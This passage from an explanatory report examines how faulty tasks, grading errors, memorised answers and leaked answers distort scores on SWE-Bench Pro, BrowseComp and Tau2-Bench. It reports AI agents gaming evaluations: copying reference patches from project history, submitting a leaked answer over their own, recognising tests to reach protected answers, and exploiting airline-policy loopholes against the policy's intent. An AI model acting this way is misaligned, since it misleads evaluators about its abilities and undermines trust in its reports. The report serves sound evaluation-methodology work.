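| Ceiling if nobody can pass the tasks with other faults | 76.7% | 75.4% |

The two reviews' counts of broken tasks differ by almost 50, but their ceilings are only about one point apart. The best score is 26 to 36 tasks above these ceilings.

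Lucky guesses can account for some of that. A model may guess the function name that a test wants, or read an ambiguous request the same way as the original programmer. If it had a one-in-five chance on each of the 170 to 180 faulty tasks, it would pass about 35 of them. That would be enough to reach 80.3% only if it also solved every other task. A model that solved 90% of the others would need to pass about half of the faulty ones, which is unlikely to happen by luck.

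A model more plausibly passes so many of these tasks by recalling the original code, which contains the details that the descriptions leave out. GPT-5.2 met the hidden edit_only requirement this way on SWE-bench Verified.

Models could also copy the answer during the test. The SWE-Bench Pro tasks came with each project's full version history, including the later commit that contained the reference patch. Morph cites a bug report from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in the mini-swe-agent harness, exploited this on 21 of 100 tasks. The harness's maintainers closed the report within a week. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because of such copying and replaced it with DeepSWE, a benchmark from Datacurve. The change raised OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, past Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus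 4.8.

This kind of copying can easily be mistaken for a training gain. Reinforcement learning may make a model search files more thoroughly, which makes it more likely to find the answer. An outsider would need the records of the model's runs to notice the copying, because the final patch and the score look the same either way.

The starting score may also be too low. The 23.3% comes from Scale's first test of GPT-5, but Scale's leaderboard now lists GPT-5 at 41.8% with high reasoning effort. Some of Scale's runs had a cost cap and a 50-turn limit, while the others had no cost cap and a 250-turn limit. Up to 18 of the 57 points gained in eight months may therefore reflect looser limits rather than newer models. The best result on the leaderboard, 61.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, is below every estimate of the ceiling.

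### Faulty grading also hides improvement

Recall and copying inflate a gain, but faulty tests can shrink one. Datacurve, which competes with Scale, estimated that SWE-Bench Pro's graders accept 8.5% of incorrect solutions and reject 24% of correct ones, according to Morph. If t is the share of tasks that a model truly solves, its expected score is

score = 0.76t + 0.085(1 − t) = 0.085 + 0.675t

A perfect model would score 76%, which happens to match the ceilings calculated from OpenAI's audit. A real improvement of ten points would appear as 6.75 points. The formula assumes errors are spread evenly across models and tasks, but recall breaks that assumption.

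Scale has not confirmed Datacurve's figures, and their meaning is not entirely clear. Morph adds them together and concludes that the graders get about a third of all attempts wrong. Adding them makes sense only if both are shares of all attempts, and in that case the formula above doesn't apply.

### The makers' revision

Scale released SWE-Bench Pro V2 on 22 September 2026. Morph describes it as a validated set of 642 public tasks, 89 fewer than before. The agent works offline, and the harness grades its patch in a fresh copy of the environment. These rules prevent some kinds of cheating, but they don't affect what a model remembers from training.

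Scale also reports that the reference patches pass on all 642 tasks. This helps detect broken software environments but not narrow tests, because the tests were written to go with the reference patch, so it always has the right function names. Scale removed far fewer tasks than OpenAI called broken in either of its reviews. It may have repaired many of the others, or it may consider them fair.

Scores on the two versions are not comparable. Morph lists Claude Opus 5.5, released on the same day as V2, at 89.9%. If Anthropic used the original 731 tasks, the model passed at least 96 of the 170 that OpenAI's agent-assisted review found to have faults that may block honest solutions. If it used V2, the same score might need no special explanation.

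Scale's private tasks provide another check for contamination because their code was never public. In Scale's first results, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% on the public tasks to 17.8% on the private ones, and GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. Either leaked public answers or harder private code would produce such a drop. Morph's table shows a much bigger drop for GPT-5, from 41.8% to 14.9%, but it compares the newer public score with the original private one, so much of the drop may come from a change in settings.

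### Would maintainers accept the patches?

Even a sound test checks only some of what a software project needs. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four software maintainers to review 296 patches by five models, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

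The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model whose patches passed the tests and won approval on 34% of tasks would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24.2 points lower than the official ones, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

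Some of these patches were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the software or failed to fix the reported problem, which means the tests were too weak. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after review. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the style problems. However, the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to write new tests, which favoured the models. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

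The results suggest that the official score can either overstate or understate gains between models. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 30 to 51, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number rose only from 60 to 63, and the main improvement was in code quality, which the official score doesn't measure. Over the whole period, approval by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the official score (standard error 5.5). When METR included only the models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1).

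METR also has some evidence that supports the benchmark. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. OpenAI found that 59.4% of the tasks it audited were faulty, but it was asking a different question. Its engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct repair, in tasks chosen because a strong model kept failing them. METR's maintainers judged whether particular failed patches were good enough to accept, and a patch can fail an unfair test and still be wrong. With only 27 tasks in METR's sample, the true share of tasks with a wrongly rejected patch could also be as high as 19%.

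## BrowseComp: memory and leaked answers in web-search tests

A BrowseComp score can overstate how well an agent searches the web. The model may already know the answer from training, or the agent may find the answer posted online with the question. Similarly, agents on SWE-Bench Pro could find a fix in a project's version history.

Both problems can make a training gain look like better searching. A newer version of a model may know more, or it may read more pages and come across leaked answers more often.

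### Answering without the web

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports how well models answer BrowseComp questions without tools, relying only on what they learned in training. Each model had four attempts per question, and the researchers counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions, while five other models solved between 19.7% and 25.5%.

Allowing four attempts also raises the figure. A model that solves 44.5% of questions within four attempts has an average single-attempt success rate between 13.7% and 44.5%. The rate is 13.7% if the model has the same chance of solving every question, since 1 − (1 − 0.137)⁴ = 0.445, and 44.5% if it solves some questions on every attempt and the rest on none.

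Models with similar BrowseComp scores can differ in how much they rely on search rather than memory. With tools and four attempts, MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 69.8%. Search accounted for 28.5 points of MiniMax's score and 49.4 points of DeepSeek's. The comparison is slightly unfair to DeepSeek, because the researchers switched off its reasoning mode when they tested its memory without tools.

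A right answer without tools doesn't show that a model trained on BrowseComp, and the researchers stress that wide knowledge is not the same as contamination. A model trained on many texts about football and French cinema might answer the earlier question about the World Cup scorer's wife without having seen that question. Deleting every copy of the benchmark from the training data would not prevent this. Such knowledge is useful to anyone who wants an answer, and it is a problem only when readers take the BrowseComp score as a measure of searching.

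### Searching without the supporting pages

The researchers then tested whether agents could search without confirming what they already believed. They used BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs some of BrowseComp's questions with a fixed collection of documents. Labels show which documents support the answer to each question, which are irrelevant, and which look relevant but don't help. The researchers removed all the supporting documents and let the agents search the rest.

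Every model scored lower than it had without search. The average fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers conclude that agents mainly use search to confirm their own guesses and go wrong when they find no confirmation. This fits the records of ordinary runs, where the key information in more than half of the agents' queries had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. When agents did retrieve a supporting document, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

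The instructions may explain part of the drop. In the test without tools, the researchers told the models to commit to a candidate that fitted most of the clues, and to guess if unsure. In the search test, they asked for a rigorous investigation with cross-checked sources. An agent that had the right guess but no support for it may have dropped the guess to follow those instructions. Many of the remaining documents also looked relevant and could lead it to a wrong answer. The experiment shows that agents easily abandon correct guesses, but it is weaker evidence that they cannot discover anything new.

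### Questions about the last 90 days

To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each of which depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the set. They took these facts from databases of news, films, video games, sport, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and left out widely reported events. In one example, the answer is the title of a film from two production companies, one of which is named after a budgeting method that starts every cycle from zero. Reviewers dropped a question if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes, or if older pages contained the same facts.

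Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp in the same harness. The paper's summary gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but its detailed results show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, averaging 28.6.

The new questions might just be harder, as might contest problems written after a training cut-off. The researchers therefore had a separate group of people try both sets, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. The group solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, which is good evidence that the new set is not much harder for people.

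Factors other than memory may still make it harder for agents. All the agents used the same search service, which returned up to ten results per query and may cover recent pages about obscure subjects poorly. Background knowledge also helps an agent decide where to look, which is part of searching well. So the average drop of 28.6 points is not necessarily the amount that memory adds to a BrowseComp score.

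The researchers also argue that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance on new questions. They report a correlation of 0.74 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. The figure is this low largely because of one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which came last on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.92. Models scored much lower on the new questions, but the other ten stayed in mostly the same order.

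### Finding the published answer

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the problem of agents finding leaked answers during a test. They ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions written by experts. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page with the benchmark's name in its address. By this measure, about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions were contaminated.

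Some of these pages were copies that other people had uploaded without the original's access restrictions. In one run, an agent worked out its own answer to an HLE question, found a different answer in one of these copies, and submitted the copy's answer instead.

Contaminated questions might be easier than others, so Han and colleagues ran the same questions again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. The effect on a whole benchmark is

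inflation = share of questions with a leak × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy on the same questions without it)

For HLE, this gives 0.034 × 15, or about half a point. The true figure could be higher, because the check covered only one website. Han and colleagues also limited the search to pages published before each benchmark's release, which lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA. The drop could mean other sites also contained leaked answers, but the date limit also removed ordinary pages that might have helped.

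They recommended BrowseComp as a better test for search agents because its makers had designed it to require searching. BrowseComp's answers have since leaked too.

### Three grades of leak

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, point out that an agent can retrieve a benchmark's page without seeing the answer. They distinguish three grades of contamination:

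- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include an address that points to the benchmark or to a site known for hosting such material, but the agent has not yet opened the page.
- Question-context leakage: the agent opens a page with the question's wording, or the passage the question came from, but without the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: the agent opens a page with both the question and its answer.

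They studied medical and science questions, not BrowseComp. Most of their results come from Tongyi DeepResearch, an Alibaba agent whose full search records can be inspected. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened a page containing the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions. Its provisional answer was right in 19% of cases just before it opened such a page and in 79% just after. Part of that rise comes from counting steps with no provisional answer as wrong.

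Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from 149 HLE questions in biology, chemistry and medicine. The agent scored 24.83% on all 149 questions and 20.78% on the 77 that showed no sign of a leak. Treating the difference as inflation assumes those 77 questions were as hard as the rest.

That assumption is doubtful. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the same subtraction gives −1.5 points, although a leak is unlikely to lower a score. An agent probably searches for longer when a question is hard, which gives it more chances to find a benchmark page. The HLE agent opened a page with an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, so copying can account for at most 2.0 of the 4 points.

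The figure can also be higher than 4%. On MedMCQA, the agent got about 95% of the 507 leaked questions right. Without web search, it solved 72.5% of the whole set. If it would have solved the leaked questions at that same rate without search, the leaks added about 5 points to its score.

A high rate of leaks can have little effect on a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It answered 97% of them correctly without web search and 99% with it.

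### Anthropic's corrected scores

The best measurement for BrowseComp itself comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, Anthropic checked its runs with an improved cheating detector and lowered the scores it had published a month earlier. It made similar corrections for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in that model's *System Card* (2026). In the multi-agent setup, one agent plans the work and others search.

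| Model and setup | First published | Corrected | Answers flagged | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | 7 |

For the single-agent runs, Anthropic marked every flagged answer as wrong. For the multi-agent run of Opus 4.6, it blocked the pages containing leaked answers and reran the 11 flagged questions, and the model still got eight right. Marking all 11 wrong would have cut the score by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. Marking every flagged answer as wrong therefore exaggerates the effect of the leak, and a rerun gives a better estimate.

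These corrections are small. The standard error of Opus 4.6's score is about 1.0 point, four times the correction. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.6 scores 20 points higher than Opus 4.5 when both use the same average number of tokens, and a leak this small could not produce that lead.

These figures are a low estimate of how much leaks can raise scores. They cover only the cases that Anthropic's earlier detection program had missed, so an agent running without such a check could gain more. The program looks for answers found during the test, not for knowledge from training. Anthropic also found that an agent can recognise that it is being tested and reach answers that the test's makers had protected.

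A leak worth half a point matters more when developers compare the leading models. Steel.dev, a website that collects published scores, listed six BrowseComp results between 90.1% and 92.2% in October 2026. Half a point could change their order, but so could sampling noise. The harness can have a much larger effect. Steel.dev lists OpenAI's own figure of 82.7% for GPT-5.4, but the model scored 72.1% in *LiveBrowseComp*'s harness, which does not summarise earlier messages when a run gets long.

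### Blocked sites, fixed collections and new questions

The simplest remedy is to block websites that have the answers. For HLE, Anthropic blocks a list of sites in both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviews the record of every run, and people check the runs it flags. Even so, Anthropic later found three more cases of cheating and lowered Opus 4.6's HLE score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

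A block list only works for sites that someone has thought to include. Han and colleagues found that some uploaders had removed a benchmark's canary string, so filters that look for the string can miss copies too. They recommend using several layers of filters and searching the retrieved text for the exact wording of the questions. Like the rest of the harness, the block list has to be the same for both versions of a model being compared.

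In BrowseComp-Plus, every agent searches the same fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. The pages therefore cannot change between tests of two checkpoints, and a leaked answer can turn up only if it is already in the collection. A tester can also change the search program while keeping the documents the same, to measure how much of a score depends on the program. But a fixed collection does not stop models from answering from memory, and they can answer many of the questions without opening a document. The collection also leaves out some of the work of searching the real web, where useful pages may be missing or hard to open.

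Of these remedies, only new questions deal with memory. People wrote the LiveBrowseComp questions, which makes the set expensive to extend. For *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 800 questions instead, half in English and half in Chinese. One agent searches the web for recent facts and drafts a question. Another discards facts that are unreliable or too well known, and a third maps the steps to the answer and looks for shortcuts. The final answer must depend on a fact from 2026 or later.

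Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the English questions, scoring 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without them. Most of the other models scored below 5% without tools. People solved 22% of a sample within two hours per question.

Some of the automatically written questions contain errors. People checked 400 of them and found that 87.8% had correct evidence, clear wording and an answer that followed from the evidence. If nobody can properly answer the other 12.2%, the highest attainable score is about 88%.

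EvoBrowseComp's harness can also hide an improvement, because it allows only 40 uses of the search and page-opening tools per question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% at its high reasoning setting but 16.5% at the maximum setting, where it went over the limit on 75.5% of the questions. Training that made a model search more persistently could therefore lower its score.

These questions will become old, as LiveCodeBench's dated problems do. The researchers plan to replace EvoBrowseComp's questions only once a year, because recent facts are scarce and writing the first set took about 40,000 GPU hours. Both new sets are also on Hugging Face, where Han and colleagues found the leaked copies of older tests, so testers will need to block those pages too.

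## Tau2-Bench: faults in simulated customer-service tasks

Tau2-Bench scores are hard to interpret. Auditors have found many wrong answers in the benchmark's answer key, and the language model that plays the customer also makes mistakes. There is little direct evidence that the answers have leaked.

### A retail task from start to finish

Barres and colleagues print the instructions for a retail customer called Ivan Hernandez, who wants to know when his order will arrive. If it has not shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If the agent can't cancel a single item, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. Otherwise he will keep the order.

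Only the model that plays Ivan sees these instructions. The agent has the shop's written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. It must first identify Ivan by email address, which he has forgotten, or by name and postcode. Under the policy, it may cancel a pending order only as a whole, and it must send the refund to the original payment method. If Ivan did not pay with a gift card, the agent should explain these rules, and he should decide to keep the order.

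When the conversation ends, the harness compares the database with the state that a list of expected actions would have produced. For some tasks it also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts. If Ivan paid by credit card, the database should not change, so an agent that cancels the order fails, however well it handled the rest.

### Passing by doing nothing

An agent can also leave the database unchanged by never helping Ivan. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out a checklist for tests of agents, reports that an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks on the earlier τ-bench. GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench came out, passed about 35% of the airline tasks.

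The idle agent does well on airline tasks because many customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. Tau2-Bench kept the same database check for its airline and retail tasks. Training that made a model refuse more often could therefore raise its airline score without making it better at judging which requests to refuse. Telecom tasks are safer in this respect because the program that generates them checks that the problem persists until someone has carried out the whole solution.

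### Succeeding on every attempt

Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. If the agent has the same chance p of succeeding on every task and its attempts are independent, its pass^k is pᵏ. Such an agent with a 90% success rate has a pass^4 of 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

Some tasks are harder than others, so the benchmark calculates pass^k for each task and averages the results. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth scores 90% on both pass^1 and pass^4. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in one attempt and on about 25% in all eight attempts. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%, so its failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks.

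To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and calculates the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k for one task = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three successes in four runs, pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%, and pass^4 is zero.

A task with an impossible answer lowers pass^1 and pass^4 equally, but a vague task can lower pass^4 more. Suppose a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and the answer key accepts only one. An agent that picks a card at random passes half the time, but it passes all four attempts only about 6% of the time. A low pass^4 can therefore come from vague tasks as well as from an unreliable agent.

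### Wrong answers in the key

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench. In one retail task, the expected action exchanges an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different version of the product. In an airline task, the expected actions include giving a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer does not want to do. Answer keys for other tasks list the wrong passengers or accept only one of several valid outcomes.

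They also judged the customer's instructions too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. They estimate that the faults limited scores to about 70% on airline and 92% on retail, and say that the problems persisted in Tau2-Bench.

The table shows how much three models' scores changed when the researchers corrected the answers and filled in the missing instructions. Each score is an average of three runs.

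| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first on the airline tasks. The rankings in both columns are uncertain because there are only 50 tasks. When Inspect Evals ran GPT-5 once on each of Tau2-Bench's airline tasks, the standard error was 7.1 points. But GPT-5's rise of 33.6 points is far too large to be noise, and it came entirely from changes to the tasks.

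The corrections also changed how much a safeguard appeared to improve scores. Cuadron and colleagues were testing one that reminds the agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm each change to the database. It raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks and by 3.1 on the corrected ones. Asking for confirmation may have cleared up ambiguities in the original instructions that the corrections removed. Cuadron and colleagues write that the safeguard's gains are consistently larger on the corrected tasks, but their results show this in only four of six comparisons.

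Another way to deal with faulty tasks is to drop them. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. The best score listed is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the remaining 26. These figures imply that the leading agents passed about a third of the faulty tasks.

Sierra has since repaired the benchmark. Its *tau2-bench* repository page lists more than 75 task fixes in τ³-bench, the version released in March 2026, and credits the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues. A developer that tested its old model before the fixes and its new model after them would count the fixes' effect on the score as a gain from training.

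### Solutions the key did not foresee

A stronger model can also lose points by finding a solution that the task writers had not considered. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes simulated airline customers who wanted to change their basic economy flights, even though the policy forbids such changes. Instead of refusing, the model sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one. In other cases, it noticed that the policy allows upgrades from basic economy and flight changes in the higher class, so it upgraded the customer and then changed the flight. These attempts failed because the answer key required a refusal.

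Whether these were good solutions depends on what the airline wanted. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, says the model failed because its way of helping was unanticipated. The system card more critically describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the policy. When Anthropic stated in the policy that changes were not allowed by any route, the model stopped using the loopholes.

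Anthropic made its own version of the airline tasks that corrects the loopholes and other faults, and submitted the fixes to the benchmark's maintainers.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 tied on the original tasks, almost exactly at the 70% limit that Cuadron and colleagues had estimated. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5 led by 10.4 points. The faults had probably hidden a real improvement, though the lead is borderline by Wang's rule of thumb, which requires about 10.5 points on a test of this size. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, and it decided how to treat solutions found by its own new model. It advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

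### Mistakes by the simulated customer

Even when the answer key is correct, an agent can fail because the simulated customer misstates its request or ends the conversation too soon. Barres and colleagues sampled conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and had two people review each one. They counted an error as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

| Domain | Conversations | With any customer error | With a critical error |
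|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

At the airline error rate, a perfect agent would score about 87% on one attempt. If the errors occurred at random, its pass^4 would be 57%. Telecom customers made fewer errors. Barres and colleagues attribute this to the simulated phone, whose status the customer can read with a tool instead of having to invent an answer.

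Changing the model that plays the customer can move an agent's score by more than many published training gains. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the corrected benchmark and varied only the customer model. Across seven customer models, GPT-5.5's average score over the four domains ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and its score on the retail tasks alone ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%.

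One customer model, GPT-5.4-mini, accounts for about half of the range in the averages. Without it, the averages run from 72.0% to 79.6%. This 7.6-point range is closer to the result in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which found differences of up to 9 points on τ-bench's retail tasks. *Rufus-Air*, the open post-training recipe, reports changes of up to 23.7 points on Tau2-Bench from switching the simulated customer.

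In 24.4% of the conversations where GPT-5.5 succeeded, Jain and Sandhu found that the simulated customer had broken at least one of its instructions. Most often, it volunteered information before the agent asked for it. This barely changed the success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average, so it passed without doing all of the fact-finding that the task was meant to test. The true rate of customer errors may be higher, because the language model that judged the conversations missed some. In telecom, a mechanical check found 54 conversations in which the customer had skipped a necessary action, and the judge had flagged no errors in 23 of them.

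Results in *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, suggest that changing the simulated customer affects some agents' scores more than others, so comparisons between agents may not be valid. On J-tau's retail tasks, gpt-oss-120b scored 75.7% and Kimi K3 scored 49.1%. On SEATau, another Japanese version with different instructions for the customer, Kimi K3 scored higher, with 69.0% to gpt-oss-120b's 62.9%. Other differences between the two versions may also have contributed to the reversal.

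The choice of customer model matters less in some settings. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of long business tasks, found that agents' scores varied little between customer models. With clearer instructions, the number of tasks in which the customer broke the rules fell from four out of 50 to none, though a change that small could be chance.

People behave differently from all of these simulated customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on τ-bench's 165 tasks. The models were more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong. Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated customers underestimated how well agents did with real people on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

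### Training on similar tasks

A developer can raise an agent's Tau2-Bench score by training it on similar tasks, without using any from the benchmark. The developer can write another shop policy, fill another database with invented customers, have a language model play them, and reward the agent when the database ends up in the right state. The agent practises checking identities, asking for confirmation before each change and refusing requests that break the rules. It also gets used to how simulated customers talk.

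Telecom makes this especially easy, because a program built 2,285 tasks from a small set of faults, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. A developer could train on the other 2,171 and truthfully report that no test task was in the training data, even though that data would include every fault in the test. Sierra's repository also has an interface for reinforcement learning, with separate training and test tasks. Evaluation uses both sets by default, so a developer that trains on the training tasks should report results only on the test tasks.

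*Rufus-Air* gives some evidence of how far such practice carries over to other tasks. Its supervised fine-tuning data included the public AReaL-tau2-data collection. The developers' overlap filter found no matches with Tau2-Bench, though it could miss a reworded task. A later stage of reinforcement learning on general tool use raised the retail score from 74.0% to 83.8%. It also added 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many kinds of software tools, so the model seems to have learned something useful outside customer service.

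The finished model's telecom score looks more specialised. The table compares the model with GLM-4.5-Air, which other developers post-trained from the same pre-trained model. Rufus-Air's developers tested both in the same harness.

| Test | GLM-4.5-Air | Rufus-Air | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench telecom | 32.7% | 93.0% | 60.3 |
| Tau2-Bench airline | 77.0% | 84.0% | 7.0 |
| Tau2-Bench retail | 80.7% | 85.3% | 4.6 |
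| MCP-Atlas | 35.9% | 45.3% | 9.4 |

A general improvement in customer service is unlikely to add 60 points in one domain and only five to seven in the others. Practice on telecom-like tasks could explain the pattern, but so could better training in guiding a customer through repairs, which only the telecom tasks require. Anthropic's telecom scores show a similar jump, from 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 98.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the two models were within a point of each other on retail and on the corrected airline scores. The cause can't be determined from the scores alone, and a new domain with its own policy and tools would be a better test of whether the skill carries over.

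The clearest known leak was in an agent's harness. The leaderboard removed the agent in December 2025 because its file of worked examples contained test tasks, according to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page. Tasks could also leak through training, since they and their expected actions are public. The wrong answers in the original key could help detect such leaks. An agent that follows the policy should fail the task with the $150 certificate, so a model that repeatedly matches wrong answers like that one has probably seen the key.

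## What a credible test of a training gain requires

Suppose a developer announces that reinforcement learning raised its model's score on a set of coding tasks from 70% to 73%. The developer has both checkpoints and the training data, so it can test this claim far more thoroughly than outsiders can. It should first work out how many tasks it needs, because most of the benchmarks it might use are too small.

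### How many items a 3-point gain takes

The answer depends on how often the two versions disagree, meaning that one solves an item and the other fails it. If they disagree on 20% of the items, a 3-point gain consists of new successes on 11.5% of the items and new failures on 8.5%. The number of items for a paired comparison is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × disagreement / gain²

The 1.96 sets the risk of mistaking luck for a real difference at 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power at 80%, so it detects a real gain of this size four times in five. Here n is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20 / 0.03², or about 1,700 items.

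The same formula gives the smallest gain that a test of fixed size can reliably detect, which is 2.80 × √(disagreement / n). The table shows this gain for each of the five benchmarks, with one run per item.

| Benchmark | Items | Detectable gain at 20% disagreement | Detectable gain at 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | None | None |
| Tau2-Bench, three original domains | 279 | 7.5 points | 5.3 points |
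| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench, public release | 1,055 | 3.9 points | 2.7 points |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |

A 3-point gain on a 30-problem contest is less than one problem. If the old and new versions differ on six problems, McNemar's test reaches significance only when the new version solves all six and the old version solves none, and a true 3-point gain produces that result about 4% of the time. Collecting the 1,700 problems needed to detect such a gain reliably would take nearly 60 years at 30 problems a year. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 items per language, so it does not rank systems by language.

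On SWE-bench Verified, a true gain of 3 points would reach significance only about a third of the time. When it did, the measured gain would be at least 3.9 points, the threshold for significance. A developer that tests many small improvements this way and publishes only the significant ones will therefore overstate their size.

### A plan written in advance

A developer with five benchmarks, ten checkpoints and several prompts can nearly always find a 3-point gain somewhere. It can rule that out through preregistration, which means writing down before the final runs which tests count, how it will choose the checkpoint, how many runs it will do and how it will analyse them. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators review and approve their experiments before they start working with the model. It builds on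 a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2026. Adopting these practices is voluntary, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains.

If a gain on any of the five benchmarks would count, each needs a stricter threshold. Five independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Testing each at the 1% level brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but detecting a 3-point gain then takes about 2,600 items per benchmark instead of 1,700.

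The statistics are not a serious obstacle. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired comparison to any number of models or checkpoints. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST also favours statistical models of this general type, which can measure uncertainty more precisely if the analyst specifies them correctly. Free software such as Chandrahas's *evalci* (2026) calculates a difference in scores and its margin of error from a table of item results. When Chandrahas reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction for the 36 possible comparisons.

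A plan takes almost no computing time, but the developer can no longer change course without explaining why. A private plan is of little use to readers, because a developer could write several and reveal only the one that worked. A dated public copy would prevent this. A company that wants to keep an unreleased model secret could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan first and the text at launch.

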